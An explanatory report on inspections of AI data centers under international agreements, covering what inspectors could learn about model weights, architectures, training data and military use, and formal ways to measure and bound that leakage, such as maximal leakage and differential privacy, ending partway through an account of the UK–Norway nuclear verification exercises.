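# Measuring what inspections of AI facilities reveal about model weights, architectures, training data and military uses

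## What an AI inspection could reveal and why it matters

In an AI inspection, an outside party checks whether a data center or laboratory complies with an agreement about how its owner builds or uses artificial intelligence. The agreement may be a treaty, a national law or a contract with an auditor. The *host* is the state or company whose facility is inspected. The *inspector* is the party that checks compliance, including its staff and devices. Cryptography papers call them the prover and the verifier. Inspections between states so far exist only in proposals and small pilots.

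Inspectors who can see enough to check compliance can usually see other things as well. In an AI facility, these may include the trained model, which is a file that a thief can copy, and work for customers, possibly including the armed forces. Any host will want to know how much an inspection would reveal before agreeing to one, but most answers so far have been qualitative.

### What inspectors would check and touch

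Most proposals concern large-scale computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers uses of thousands of AI chips over several months and divides the inspector's job in two. For uses the host declares, the inspector has to confirm that the models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, the inspector has to confirm that the time of every known data center is accounted for and that no hidden data centers exist. The hardware firm Amodo gives some typical claims in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*: that certain chips do only inference (running a finished model) and no training, that the model in service is the one that passed a set of tests, or that training follows agreed code and data.

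To check claims like these, inspectors would need access to much of the facility. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech approach in which inspectors walk through the building, count the chips in the racks and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. They also describe "compute accounting", in which the host keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* combines taps on the network cables with recomputation, which means rerunning declared jobs and comparing the results. Baker and colleagues add power sensors, interviews with staff and protected channels for whistleblowers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes the broadest access,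 a "Whole-Lab Inspection" in which US and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies and read their internal messages and worklogs.

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an agreement soon, but the less mature the technology, the more inspectors must see for themselves, and the host cannot easily limit what they learn. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that engineers can write code that keeps and transmits only what a job requires, and that both sides can read the code to confirm this. Nobody can give the same guarantee about what a human inspector remembers and passes on.

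### Four kinds of secret

Four kinds of secrets held by a host recur in discussions of AI inspections. They differ enormously in size, measured by the number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to write each secret down.

*Weights* are the numbers a model acquires in training. Whoever has them, along with some code and suitable chips, can run the model without paying to train it. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 5.6 × 10^11 bits, or 70 gigabytes. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May 2026 research meeting on verification, puts the weights of the largest models at multiple terabytes. Two terabytes would be 1.6 × 10^13 bits, nearly thirty times as much as the 70-billion-weight model.

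A model's *architecture* is its design, including the number and width of its layers, how it divides work among specialized sub-networks, and how it handles long inputs. Suppose a rival would need to learn twenty such choices, each with sixteen plausible options. Each choice takes 4 bits to record, so the whole design takes 80 bits, the same as ten letters of plain text. The software that implements the design is far longer, but a capable rival could write it without help.

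*Training data* is the material the model learned from. Ten trillion tokens (word fragments), at 16 bits each, come to 1.6 × 10^14 bits, more than the weights of the models above. But facts about the data can take far fewer bits to convey. Whether a particular archive was included takes one bit, and the rough proportions of code, books and web pages take a few dozen.

*Military use* covers whether armed forces or intelligence agencies use the facility, and for what. The full record of such work could be very large, but the sensitive part may be a single fact, namely whether the cluster runs models for the military.

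Suppose an inspector may take one 1,000-bit report out of the facility per visit, and a dishonest inspector fills all of it with stolen information.

| Secret | Rough size in bits | Visits needed to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 70 billion at 8 bits | 5.6 × 10^11 | 560 million |
| Training data, ten trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^14 | 160 billion |
| Architecture, twenty choices | 80 | one |
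| Military use, one fact | 1 | one |

So the limit that makes stealing the weights hopeless does not protect the architecture or the military secret. A thief with a billion bits of the 70-billion-weight model has less than 0.2% of it and cannot run it, but an adversary may learn which building to target from one bit about military use. A small leak can also expose a large secret. If the host stores its weights in encrypted form and a thief already has a copy of the encrypted file, the thief needs only the 256-bit key to get the weights. A figure for leakage therefore means little without knowing which secret the bits concern, and this is a problem for formal measures of leakage.

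How much harm disclosing a given fact would do is open to dispute. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that companies publish more about training compute, data and architecture, on the grounds that leading US and Chinese firms probably know most of the industry-wide figures already. That may well be true of industry averages, but it is less reassuring about an unusual design choice in one company's newest model, which an on-site inspector might discover.

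### Intended disclosure and leakage

An inspection's *intended disclosure* is what both sides agreed the inspector should learn, for instance that a cluster ran only inference during October. *Leakage* is anything else the inspector can learn about the host's secrets. For example, the power readings used to check the October claim might also show when the host's customers are busiest or roughly how large its model is.

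Whether a disclosure counts as leakage depends on the agreement. Harack suggests that a state might want to prove that its civilian computers do no military work. Revealing whether they do is the intended disclosure under a treaty that requires such proof, but leakage under one that only caps the size of training runs. Parties therefore have to write down what they mean to protect, and the existing lists have gaps. Amodo would withhold weights, training and customer data, evaluation sets (the questions that testers put to a model) and unrelated details of infrastructure. The list does not name architecture or military use, though a generous reading of "infrastructure" might include some of each.

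The definition also covers everything an inspector *can* learn, whatever the inspector later does with it. *Article X*, a draft treaty clause from If Anyone Builds It, would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year on a party's territory. It would require inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information and pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. Even under such a duty, inspectors still see sensitive information, and a host that distrusts them will treat everything they have seen as no longer secret.

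Leakage, which gives the inspector too much information, is easy to confuse with the host's own hidden communications, which can keep the inspector from detecting violations. A cheating host may want to smuggle the results of a secret training run out of a monitored cluster, past the inspector's equipment, by varying the timing of messages or hiding data in their headers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* presents a gateway device meant to stop this. Timing can carry information in both cases, but a device that blocks the host's smuggling may do nothing to stop the inspector's equipment from recording secrets.

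### The transparency-security trade-off

The political science paper *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit arms partly because inspections do harm themselves. Arming is expensive, about 2.2% of world output in 2016, and rivals could save money by limiting it together. The usual explanation for why they rarely do is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because if inspections were harmless, a state that wanted to prove its good faith could let the other side inspect.

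Their model has two states. State B may arm. State A may offer B a settlement or take some costly action against it, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. In each period B can pay a cost *k* to try to arm, and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A still detects it with probability τ. Now suppose the two make a deal with no inspections, so that τ reflects only what A's spies and satellites can see. In slightly condensed notation, such a deal is possible only if

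δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where δ (less than 1) discounts the future, S is what the two sides together save by avoiding arms and conflict, and G is what B gains by becoming armed, compared with being caught and punished. The right side is B's temptation to cheat. The left side is the most that B stands to lose: A can use the savings S to reward B for complying, and withdraws the reward if the cheating comes to light.

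When τ is too low, the temptation to cheat is too strong and the deal fails. B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. But in the model, openness also improves A's expected outcome in a conflict and worsens B's, because inspectors may recruit informants, identify targets or notice weaknesses. If this shift is large enough, A does better by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned. B foresees this and doesn't admit inspectors. When detection and exposure are tightly linked, no level of openness produces a deal that both sides would keep.

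Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three settings that account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because, on their reading, its government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which each side could count by espionage. Most superpower agreements during the Cold War also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The explanation for Iraq's behavior is harder to establish because it depends on what a secretive government believed, but the preference for limiting weapons that could be counted from a distance is visible in the agreements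 themselves.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that monitoring from outside is of limited use for rules about AI computation, because states cannot reliably learn in detail what another state's computers are doing. They call the trade-off the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. In the model's terms, an AI agreement needs methods that raise the chance of detection without much improving the inspector's position in a conflict. Measurements of leakage would help to show whether a given method does so, but they would not be enough alone, because the model depends on how much harm the leaked information does, and the table above shows that the number of bits is a poor measure of that harm.

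### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Two tools from cryptography promise to loosen the trade-off, and both come up repeatedly in designs for AI inspections.

A *commitment* is a short fingerprint that fixes data now, so that someone can check it later without seeing it until then. Suppose the host's log entry for 1 March reads "Cluster 4: inference only". The host adds a long random string to the entry and runs both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code, often 256 bits long. The inspector receives only the code. In June, the inspector picks 1 March for a check, the host shows the entry and the random string, and the inspector repeats the calculation. If the host had changed even one letter, the codes would not match. Without the random string, the inspector could have hashed likely entries in March, such as "Cluster 4: inference only" and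 "Cluster 4: training", and learned what the entry said by seeing which one matched.

A commitment shows that a record has not changed, but not that it was true, so a host could commit to a false record. Harack therefore pairs commitments with hardware that the inspector can trust to produce them and a secure data center that both sides oversee. The host later brings its real data to the center, where it is checked against the commitments to confirm that nobody has swapped it. The inspection checks then run inside the center, and only their results leave.

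A *zero-knowledge proof* is a procedure that shows a statement to be true and reveals nothing else. For example, a color-blind inspector holds two balls that look and feel the same to her, and the host claims that one is red and the other green. The inspector hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again, and the host says whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, the host could only guess, with a half chance of being right each time and about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. Even after twenty correct answers, the inspector doesn't know which ball is red, because each answer told her only whether the balls had been swapped, which she already knew.

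In an AI facility, the statement being proved might be that a certain output came from the model whose weights match an earlier commitment. The proof would hide the weights but not the statement itself, so if the two sides chose a sensitive statement, that information would still be revealed. The main practical obstacle has been the computation required. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that producing such proofs has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, and that research groups have been closing the gap.

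### AI verification in late 2026

Interest in verification rose sharply in the second half of 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a US policy institute. In September, the US and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Neither agreement requires inspectors. Outside audits are closer to inspections, and US AI labs have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House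 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

Verification technology is not yet mature. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data center computations would be unverifiable if states adopted them immediately, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expected only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by US, Chinese and other researchers, says only that the available mechanisms "vary in maturity". *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 1 December 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down.

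Some of the technology for protecting secrets during an inspection does work. *Confidential computing* is a set of chip features that keep data encrypted in use and certify which code ran. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the nonprofit's largest test so far. The research institute AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each put unpublished questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model inside protected hardware. The testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the responses. The announcement gives no figure for how much the results might have revealed about the model. An earlier trial, by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024, is weaker evidence than it can appear. Harack writes that the trial ran code against private data, but OpenMined, whose software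 it used, says that both sides worked with public stand-ins, the old GPT-2 model and part of a public biology dataset. Harack also doubts that current confidential computing would withstand a determined attack by a state such as the United States or China.

Searches up to early December 2026 turned up no public trial of an AI inspection that had measured leakage. The closest is a project described in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the startup Lucid Computing. Lucid is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers, with sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in total, at a government-funded research institute. The institute writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance, runs the attacks, and will publish the results even if they are bad. The targets include side channels, which are unintended sources of information such as power draw or timing.

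Lucid's criteria for success, however, concern how well the equipment catches a cheating host. Estimates of computation from power readings must come within 10% of benchmarks. The system must detect if someone moves the chips without permission or sends more network traffic than approved, and Lucid must fix every serious software flaw that the attackers find. No criterion limits what the inspector may learn about the model, its data or its users. Lucid says side channels will be "bounded and measured, not eliminated", so the first public figure for how much they leak may come from these two servers, but Lucid has not published one yet.

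## Formal measures and limits of leakage

Privacy and security researchers quantify leakage in several ways. They treat the secret, such as a model's architecture, as an unknown quantity X, and what the inspector observes, such as a list of test results, as Y. They then ask how much Y reveals about X. A *leakage bound* is a proven upper limit on that amount under stated assumptions. Different measures can give very different figures for the same inspection, so a host needs to know which measure is used in any bound it accepts.

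### Counting the possible results

The simplest bound comes from counting the outcomes an inspector can distinguish. If there are N, the inspection reveals at most log2 N bits. A pass-or-fail answer therefore reveals at most one bit. Two hundred such answers have 2^200 possible combinations, so together they reveal at most 200 bits. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) prove in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* that seeing one of N outcomes multiplies the chance of guessing any feature of the secret by at most N. These limits hold even if the inspector chooses each question after hearing the previous answer, because only the answers leave the facility.

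Limiting an inspector to 200 yes-or-no answers protects weights very well. An inspector who considers every setting of a 5.6 × 10^11-bit weight file equally likely has a 1 in 2^560,000,000,000 chance of guessing it before the inspection and at most a 1 in 2^559,999,999,800 chance afterward. Real weights are less uncertain than the file size suggests, but for a large model trained from scratch, the margin is so wide that this hardly matters. The margin is smaller if the host has lightly modified a published model, because only the modifications are secret.

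Smaller secrets remain exposed. One yes-or-no answer can reveal whether the armed forces use a cluster, and 80 well-chosen answers can identify an architecture that takes 80 bits to describe. Even a 256-bit encryption key is at risk, because leaking 200 bits of it would leave only 2^56 possible keys, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all.

The count must include every outcome the inspector can distinguish. If each of the 200 answers can also be "inconclusive", the limit rises to 317 bits. If each yes-or-no answer can arrive at any second within an hour and the inspector can record when, each answer has 7,200 distinguishable forms and the limit rises to about 2,560 bits. Refusals also count, because refusing to answer a question can itself disclose something, as Dwork and Roth (2014) warn in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. The parties can lower the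 limit by fixing the questions in advance and stopping at the first failure. The inspection then has only 201 possible endings (a failure at one of the 200 questions, or none), and the limit falls to 7.7 bits.

### Average uncertainty and the chance of a correct guess

Counting a test's possible results gives an upper limit on what it can reveal. A noisy test may reveal much less, and calculating how much less requires probabilities. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that the armed forces use a certain cluster. She runs a power check that reports either "bursts" or "steady". It reports bursts for 80% of military clusters and 10% of civilian ones. Out of 100 clusters like this one, 10 would be military and 90 civilian, so the check would report bursts for 8 military clusters and 9 civilian ones. If it reports bursts for this cluster, her estimate should therefore rise from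 10% to 8 in 17, or about 47%.

The standard measures disagree about how much this check leaks:

| Measure | Leakage of the power check, in bits |
|---|---|
| Counting bound | 1 |
| Mutual information | 0.16 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0 |
| g-leakage, if finding a military cluster is worth nine times as much as clearing a civilian one | 0.77 |
| Maximal leakage | 0.77 |

*Mutual information* comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about the secret:

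H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of each possible secret x. Mutual information is the average fall in entropy when the inspector sees the result:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

In the power check, the inspector starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty and ends, on average, with 0.31, so the mutual information is 0.16 bits.

Mutual information is an average, so it can hide a large risk of losing an entire secret. Issa and colleagues retell an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, adapted here to a 256-bit encryption key and two faulty inspection devices. Device A prints the whole key if the key is a multiple of eight, and otherwise prints only the number 1. Device B always prints the first 33 bits of the key. The mutual information is 32.2 bits for A and 33 bits for B, so A looks slightly safer. But an inspector with device A has at least a one-in-eight chance of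 getting the entire key, while with device B her chance of guessing it is 1 in 2^223. Mutual information is a good measure of how much data a channel can carry over many uses, which is what Shannon designed it for, but it is not a reliable measure of a host's risk of losing its key in a single inspection.

Smith proposed measuring the inspector's chance of guessing the secret in one try. *Min-entropy leakage* is the logarithm of the factor by which that chance grows:

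log2 [ Σ p(y) max p(x | y) / max p(x) ]

The sum runs over the possible results y, and each maximum corresponds to the inspector's best guess. Suppose a host uses one of 16 equally likely designs and an inspection narrows them to two. The chance of a correct guess rises eightfold, from 1 in 16 to 1 in 2, so the leakage is 3 bits. By this measure device A leaks about 253 bits and device B leaks 33, so the measure correctly ranks A as leakier.

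Min-entropy leakage from the power check is zero because the check never changes the inspector's best guess. Before the check, that guess is "civilian", which is right 90% of the time. "Civilian" is still slightly more likely than "military" after a report of bursts, and much more likely after a steady report, so her overall chance of guessing right stays at 90%. But after a report of bursts, she considers military use almost five times as likely as before, which an intelligence agency would find useful when deciding where to send its spies.

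### Guesses of unequal value

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, address this with *g-leakage*. They add a gain function g, which gives the value to an adversary of each guess w when the true secret is x. It can reward a guess that is merely close, a guess at part of the secret or at one of its properties, or a correct guess within several tries. The leakage is the logarithm of the growth in the adversary's expected gain:

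log2 [ Σ p(y) max_w Σ p(x | y) g(w, x) / max_w Σ p(x) g(w, x) ]

Suppose an inspector earns nine points for correctly identifying a military cluster, one point for correctly identifying a civilian one, and nothing for a wrong guess. Before the power check, either guess earns 0.9 points on average. Afterwards, she guesses "military" if she sees bursts and "civilian" if she doesn't, which earns 0.08 × 9 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.53 points on average. That is 1.7 times as much, so the leakage is log₂ 1.7 ≈ 0.77 bits.

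The leakage depends on how many points the gain function gives each correct guess. If both correct guesses earn one point, the leakage is zero again. A host rarely knows what the inspector's government values, and writing down an accurate gain function would reveal what the host most wants to hide. This is a serious drawback in negotiations between rivals.

*Maximal leakage*, the measure that Issa and colleagues propose, avoids the choice by taking the worst case. It considers every feature of the secret that an inspector might want to guess and takes the largest growth in her chance of guessing it. This sounds impossible to calculate, since there are infinitely many such features, but Issa and colleagues prove that it comes down to a short formula:

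L(X→Y) = log2 Σ max_x P(y | x)

The leakage can be calculated by adding up each possible result's highest probability under any secret, then taking the base-2 logarithm of the sum. In the power check, the highest probabilities are 0.8 for bursts (from a military cluster) and 0.9 for a steady report (from a civilian one). They add up to 1.7, which again gives 0.77 bits.

In an example of the worst case, the cluster has ten equally likely possible users, one of which is the army, and the inspector wants to identify the actual user. The check raises her chance of guessing correctly from 10% to 17% if she guesses the army when she sees bursts and any one of the civilian users when she doesn't.

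The counting bound also follows from the formula, because no probability is greater than 1 and so the sum can't exceed the number of possible results. If a test involves no randomness, each result that can occur has a highest probability of exactly 1, and the counting bound is exact.

Maximal leakage has one important advantage over the measures above for inspections. Hosts cannot see what inspectors believe, and the formula does not use the inspector's 10% suspicion or any other estimate of how likely each secret is. It depends only on which secrets are possible and how the test responds to them. Issa and colleagues show that the figure stays the same if the inspector chooses what to guess after seeing the result, makes several guesses, needs only an approximate answer, or has any other gain function. They also warn that a channel's Shannon capacity, the usual engineering measure of how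 much it can carry, may be lower than its maximal leakage, because capacity counts only messages that get through reliably.

It has two weaknesses. First, someone has to know how likely each result is under each secret. Second, estimating these probabilities by watching a facility takes more observations the rarer the rarest secret is, with no upper limit. Testers can save time by setting up rare configurations themselves, but only the ones they think of.

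Maximal leakage is also an average over results, so a very unlikely result can reveal far more than the average. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, measure each result separately, using the logarithm of the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any secret. A report of bursts leaks 2.2 bits by this measure, because it multiplies the probability of military use by 4.7. A single answer to a yes-or-no question can therefore leak more than one bit, although the answers cannot do so on average.

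Saeidian and colleagues prove that if no result of a procedure leaks more than a given amount, the procedure cannot disclose with certainty any feature whose uncertainty exceeds that amount. (Uncertainty here is min-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the most likely value.) They consider the lack of protection for less uncertain features an advantage, because in a database these tend to be general facts about a population, which a useful study should reveal. This reasoning is sensible for medical statistics but not for a military host, whose most sensitive secret may have only one bit of uncertainty.

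### Differential privacy and repeated inspections

*Differential privacy* is a standard for publishing statistics about people without exposing any one of them. The US Census Bureau and large technology companies use it, and the US standards agency NIST considers it relatively mature, though still short of common standards. Suppose two datasets D and D′ are the same except that one contains an extra record. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

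P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

When ε is close to zero, every result is almost equally likely with or without the record, so an observer learns very little from the result about whether the record is there. A looser version adds a small number δ to the right side, roughly the probability that the guarantee fails.

Differential privacy requires randomness. The textbook chapter *Differential Privacy* (2024) shows why with an imaginary company of 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000. The company then hires Rick and updates the average to $505,000. Anyone can work out that Rick earns $630,000, although neither announcement mentioned him. An inspector could similarly work out how much computation a customer uses from a cluster's exact totals before and after the customer arrived.

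An old survey method shows how randomness can protect individual answers. Each person asked a sensitive question flips a coin in private. On tails he answers truthfully, and on heads he flips again and says yes or no according to the second flip. People whose true answer is yes say yes three-quarters of the time, and everyone else says it one-quarter of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Nobody can be sure whether any one person's yes is true, but a researcher with thousands of answers can estimate how many people's true answer is yes.

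The usual method for counts is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around a sharp peak at zero. Suppose an inspector asks how many jobs in a cluster's log used more than 1,000 chips. One job changes the count by at most one, so noise with a scale of 1/ε is enough. At ε = 0.1, the scale is 10 and the standard deviation is about 14. A true count of 340 might be reported as 329 or 352. This is accurate enough for many purposes, and the noise hides any single job.

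When inspections are repeated, however, the noise begins to average out. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, proves the basic rule for adding up the privacy loss. If each procedure uses independent noise, the probability ratios multiply, so the values of ε add. With ε = 0.1 per visit, 20 visits give ε = 2, and the combined results can shift the odds by a factor of up to e^2, or about 7.4. An inspector who was initially 50% sure that a particular job was in the log could become 88% sure, and one who was 10% sure could become 45% sure.

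Steinke also shows that this sum cannot be improved in general if the guarantee must always hold. In his example, the worst case occurs only if every noise value is positive, which has a probability of about one in a million for 20 visits. Parties that accept a small probability of failure can prove a lower total for a long series of inspections, though the improvement is small for 20 visits.

A *leakage budget* is the total leakage that the parties agree to tolerate over a period or a number of inspections. Steinke compares it to money that a designer divides among the parts of a system. A yearly budget of ε = 2 allows 20 visits at ε = 0.1 each, or four visits at ε = 0.5 each with a fifth of the noise in each count. If the parties want all 20 visits together to stay within ε = 0.1, the noise in each count needs a scale of 200, which makes a count of 340 nearly meaningless. Counting bounds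 also add up, so 20 visits with 200 pass-or-fail answers each can reveal at most 4,000 bits. If several governments inspect the same facility and might share their results, the budget has to cover all their inspections.

Dwork and Roth write that overly accurate answers to too many questions eventually destroy privacy, whatever the method. A treaty that allows an unlimited number of inspections therefore cannot keep total leakage below a fixed limit unless the answers become less and less informative.

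### Secrets larger than one record

Differential privacy works well when the secret is one record among many, such as a customer's only job on a large cluster or a single document in the training data. For a secret that involves *k* records, the factor in the definition grows from e^ε to e^(kε). If the army ran 500 of the jobs in the log, a visit at ε = 0.1 gives an exponent of 50. The odds can then shift by a factor of more than 10^21, so the guarantee still holds but gives no meaningful protection. *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) points out that group guarantees are meaningful only for groups that are small relative to the dataset, and that trade secrets can leak from a dataset's overall properties even under differential privacy.

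Related records make a secret harder to protect, even if it concerns only one of them. Saeidian and colleagues describe a medical database in which the data of a patient called Bob match those of many others. Noise that would hide a single record is too weak to hide Bob's, because the matching records amplify the effect of his data. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) lists several alternative privacy definitions for such data. Jobs from the same customer are likely to be related in this way.

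A more fundamental problem is that differential privacy is designed to protect individual records while allowing general conclusions about the dataset. Dwork and Roth give the example of a study that finds that smoking causes cancer, leading an insurer to raise a smoker's premiums. On their view, the study did not leak the smoker's information, because its conclusion would have been the same without him. This is reasonable in medical research, where the general conclusion is the purpose of the study. But if the dataset is a host's job log, the general conclusion might be that most of the cluster's work is military, which the host may want to keep secret.

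The definition doesn't fit an architecture, because the secret is the entire input and there are no separate records to add or remove. The host could instead require any two possible architectures to produce nearly the same results. Researchers call this stricter requirement *local differential privacy*, and Issa and colleagues note that some consider it too pessimistic. It can also defeat the purpose of an inspection. Suppose an agreement bans models with more than a trillion weights, and a pass-or-fail test has to satisfy ε = 0.1 for every pair of architectures, including pairs on opposite sides of the limit. If the test is equally accurate for compliant and non-compliant hosts, it can be right at most 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. A test that is right 99% of the time needs an ε of about 4.6.

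The parties need a definition that separates leakage from intended disclosure by hiding some facts and leaving others visible. The *Pufferfish* framework, which Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings build on, comes close. Its users list pairs of secrets that the results must not distinguish, and the inequality has to hold only for those pairs. For example, the list could pair "compliant and military" with "compliant and civilian" but leave out any pair that differs in compliance. The inspector could then learn whether the host complies, but not which kind of work it does.

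This approach requires the parties to state their assumptions about how the data arise, such as how much the power draw of military and civilian work differs. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) quotes Kifer and Machanavajjhala, who wrote that "assumptionless privacy definitions are a myth". The general method for choosing the noise also usually takes too much computation to be practical, because it compares probability distributions for every pair of secrets.

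Researchers have made some progress with special cases. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen, 2022) adapted two existing methods and tested them against an attack that infers properties of a whole dataset. The adapted methods made the attack less effective and kept the results much more useful than differential privacy for large groups would. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (2023) cautions that hiding properties of a whole distribution may require a lot of noise. Neither paper deals with data centers, where writing down realistic assumptions would probably be the hardest part.

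### Channels outside the model

All of these measures take Y, the inspector's observations, as given. A proof that 200 answers reveal at most 200 bits covers only the answers, not what the inspector sees on the way to the terminal, what a technician tells her over lunch or how loudly the fans run during a test. Issa and colleagues give the example of remote logins, where the software encrypts each keystroke and sends it immediately. The encryption hides the letters but not the pauses between them. Other researchers used those pauses to cut the number of passwords an attacker has to try by a factor of at least 250, a leak of about 8 bits that a proof about the encryption would not have included.

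The same thing can happen to differential privacy. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) examined a system that their employer, Google, built to analyze private data inside protected hardware. They found side channels that an insider could use to get around its differential privacy guarantee. The mathematics was sound, but it covered only the published results, and an insider could observe more. They also show that applying differential privacy to two of these channels can reduce their leakage, and one of the fixes is already in Google's open-source library. This is good evidence that engineers can bound the leakage from a known channel, but the method does not cover channels that nobody has found.

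Finding and measuring such channels is still difficult. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), in *SNPeek*, write that the security guarantees of confidential virtual machines, a common form of protected computing, exclude side channels, which leaves developers to deal with the problem themselves without a systematic way to measure it. Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, describe common mistakes in implementing differential privacy in software. For inspections, it helps to limit the physical capacity of everything that leaves the room, so that the limit also covers channels nobody thought of. It also helps to plant *canaries*, made-up secrets whose recovery would prove that a claimed bound is false.

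### What the inspector already knows

What an answer reveals depends on what other information inspectors have, so even a complete list of channels is not enough to determine it. Saeidian and colleagues repeat an example by Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor in which a statistics office publishes the average height of Lithuanian women. Someone who already knows that the American broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than that average can then work out her exact height, even if she was never in the data. Dwork and Naor proved that, under certain assumptions, no useful publication can rule out such disclosures to people with arbitrary outside knowledge.

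An AI inspection could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the host agrees to disclose a cluster's total computation for the year, and an informant has told the inspector that military work takes up a fifth of it. She can then calculate the size of the military program from the agreed figure. The counting bound still holds because the number of possible reports has not changed, but her outside knowledge makes otherwise harmless bits sensitive. Her knowledge may also be wrong or out of date. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone propose a version of min-entropy leakage that accounts for an attacker's possibly mistaken beliefs. Using it in a negotiation would require the host to know those beliefs.

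Bounds that rely on noise also require that the inspector can't generate or predict the noise. Suppose the host reverses a yes-or-no answer whenever a hidden coin lands heads. An inspector learns nothing from the answer alone, but learns the full bit if they can also see the coin. The host must not be free to choose the noise either, because a host over the limit could pick a value that brings its reported count below it.

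The host and the inspector can generate the noise jointly, using a cryptographic commitment. The host commits to a random number, the inspector then sends one of her own, and the sum of the two determines the noise. Because the host committed before seeing the inspector's number, it can't steer the sum. The inspector never sees the host's number, so she can't subtract the noise. The host would still have to prove that it added this noise to the true count, perhaps with a zero-knowledge proof.

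## The UK–Norway trial inspections and their information barrier

In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began to rehearse how foreign inspectors could check that a country had taken apart a nuclear warhead. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) forbids nuclear-armed members, such as the UK, from helping others acquire the bomb, and forbids the other members, such as Norway, from seeking that help. Norwegian inspectors would therefore have to confirm the dismantlement without learning anything useful about how to build a warhead. According to the two countries' 2010 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative*, no nuclear-armed state had attempted such research with a non-nuclear one before.

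The UK–Norway Initiative worked on two kinds of protection. *Managed access* is a set of rules on where inspectors may go and what they may see, carry and record. An *information barrier* is equipment that measures something secret and shows only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. Inspections of AI facilities would probably need both. The two countries tried them out together and published long accounts of the exercises, which are a natural place to look for figures on how much inspectors learn.

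### The exercises in Norway

The first two exercises took place in Norway, in December 2008 and June 2009, and the countries reversed their real-life roles. Norwegian experts played hosts from Torland, a fictional nuclear-armed kingdom, and British experts played inspectors from Luvania, a fictional republic without nuclear weapons. Torland had declared that it would dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs and invited Luvania to monitor the dismantlement of one. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that cannot sustain a nuclear explosion, instead of plutonium.

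This arrangement put no real secrets at risk, because the hosts had no warhead designs to reveal and the inspectors' country already had its own. The precaution was sensible, but it meant that the hosts' later judgments about leakage concerned imagined secrets.

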